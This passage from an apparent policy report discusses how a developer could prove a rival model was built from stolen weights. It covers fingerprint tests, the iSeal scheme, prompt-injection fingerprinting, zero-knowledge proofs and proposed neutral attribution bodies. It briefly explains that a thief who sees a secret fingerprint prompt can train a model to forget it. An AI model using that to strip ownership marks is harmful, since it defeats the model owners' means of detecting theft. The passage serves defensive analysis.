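Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge check for an unfair test by training several independent models and running the accuser's test on them. If the test flags all of them as copies, the judge should reject it. This is quick for small image models, which took the researchers as little as 11 minutes each to train, but hardly anyone could afford to do it with leading language models. A judge would have to use existing models instead, and should choose them before seeing any results and keep the choice secret from the accuser, who could otherwise design a test that cleared those models and still flagged the suspect model.

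Alternatively, the judge could write the test prompts if a dispute arises. With many fingerprint methods, the owner only has to commit to its weights in advance.

*iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, divides the work between two outsiders. A registration authority picks each owner's secret key at random from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and only a judge may send the test prompts. In experiments on 12 language models, the scheme succeeded every time, despite more than ten kinds of attack. But it assumes both the authority and the judge are trustworthy, and Beijing would probably not trust American ones.

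Publishing the test's code lets outsiders check part of the result without trusting either side. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, for example, has public code. If an accuser also published its prompts and the expected answers, outsiders could confirm how a Chinese model with public weights responds. They still could not confirm that the expected answers came from the secret American model.

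Revealing a mark in court may also make it less useful afterwards. Xiong and colleagues warn that a thief who sees the secret prompt and its answer there can train the model to forget them, and can share them with other thieves. The mark would still work on copies of the weights already downloaded, but the thief could remove it from the next version.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data used in it. A developer could use one to prove that the secret weights matching its published hash have a particular *SELF* fingerprint, which anyone could then compare with the suspect model's. The accused could no longer claim that the developer had taken the fingerprint from the suspect model instead of its own.

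Liu and colleagues examined a related technique, verifiable computation. They concluded that the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, because an accuser could otherwise rig the model, and that this would take far too much computation. For a comparison of weights, such a proof might be unnecessary if the accuser had published a hash of its weights before the suspect model existed, because it couldn't have tailored them to a model that didn't exist yet.

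Proving a calculation on a model with a trillion parameters would probably take a lot of computing, even if the proof didn't cover the model's training. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have used such a proof in a public accusation of model theft. Few people could check one themselves, so most would still have to trust an expert.

### Proposals for an independent attribution body

For a closed model, a private comparison by a neutral laboratory may be the only evidence that persuades outsiders, but it requires the accused company's cooperation. The laboratory would also become an attractive target for theft if it stored several developers' weights. It could avoid this by running the tests on each developer's premises and keeping only the hashes and results.

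Security experts have proposed similar bodies for cyber attacks. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, recommended a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations. The consortium would investigate major attacks at the victim's request, give the parties time to respond, and then publish its evidence and how confident it was in its findings. It would leave any punishment to others.

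Governments could volunteer information to the consortium but could not be members. Davis and colleagues argued that governments often refuse to publish their evidence, have political reasons to shape the findings, and would steer the consortium away from their own operations. They listed Microsoft and Huawei among the possible members. Including American and Chinese companies would make the group more balanced, but Microsoft and Huawei now develop AI models, so they would have an interest in many disputes about stolen weights.

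Davis and colleagues drew lessons from two earlier international inquiries. Russia denied the findings of the Dutch-led investigation into the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, and North Korea denied sinking the South Korean warship *Cheonan*. Davis and colleagues conclude that the findings were still generally accepted as credible because the teams were international and technical details were published.

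An Atlantic Council paper and Microsoft also suggested an attribution body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, though Microsoft later favoured a non-governmental one, according to a comment published by the Internet Governance Project. A University of Washington team (2017) designed an attribution organisation and recommended that it have fair geographic representation and be open about how it worked.

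None of these bodies appears to be operating as of early December 2026. Funding is one obstacle, because Davis and colleagues thought government money inappropriate, and a body that depends on technology companies may not seem neutral. Such a body would also lack the intelligence needed to solve some cases. The need for one is less urgent because others already investigate attacks. Eichensehr observes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that a new institution would take considerable time to set up, while companies and other private groups often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments do.

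Governments have also shown little interest in outside scrutiny. Eichensehr (2020) wrote that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were blocking the development of standards of evidence for attribution. The United Nations has agreed to create a permanent "Global Mechanism" on cybersecurity, which Lawfare reported would start work in March 2026. The mechanism is a forum for discussion between governments and does not investigate attacks. The United States has withdrawn from some international cyber institutions. According to *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), an article from the American think tank ITIF, the administration argues that many of them duplicate one another's work or lack accountability.

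A body that only compared AI models would have an easier task. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by a group of European and Chinese experts, separates technical attribution from political and legal attribution. A laboratory could limit itself to the technical question of whether one model derives from another, which it could answer without secret intelligence. If the suspect's weights were public, the laboratory would need only the accuser's cooperation.

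Even a laboratory that both Washington and Beijing trusted could not rebut every charge of fabrication. Beijing might accept that a Chinese company had the stolen weights but allege that American agents had planted them. To rebut that, investigators would need evidence of how the company got the weights, such as messages, payments or witnesses.
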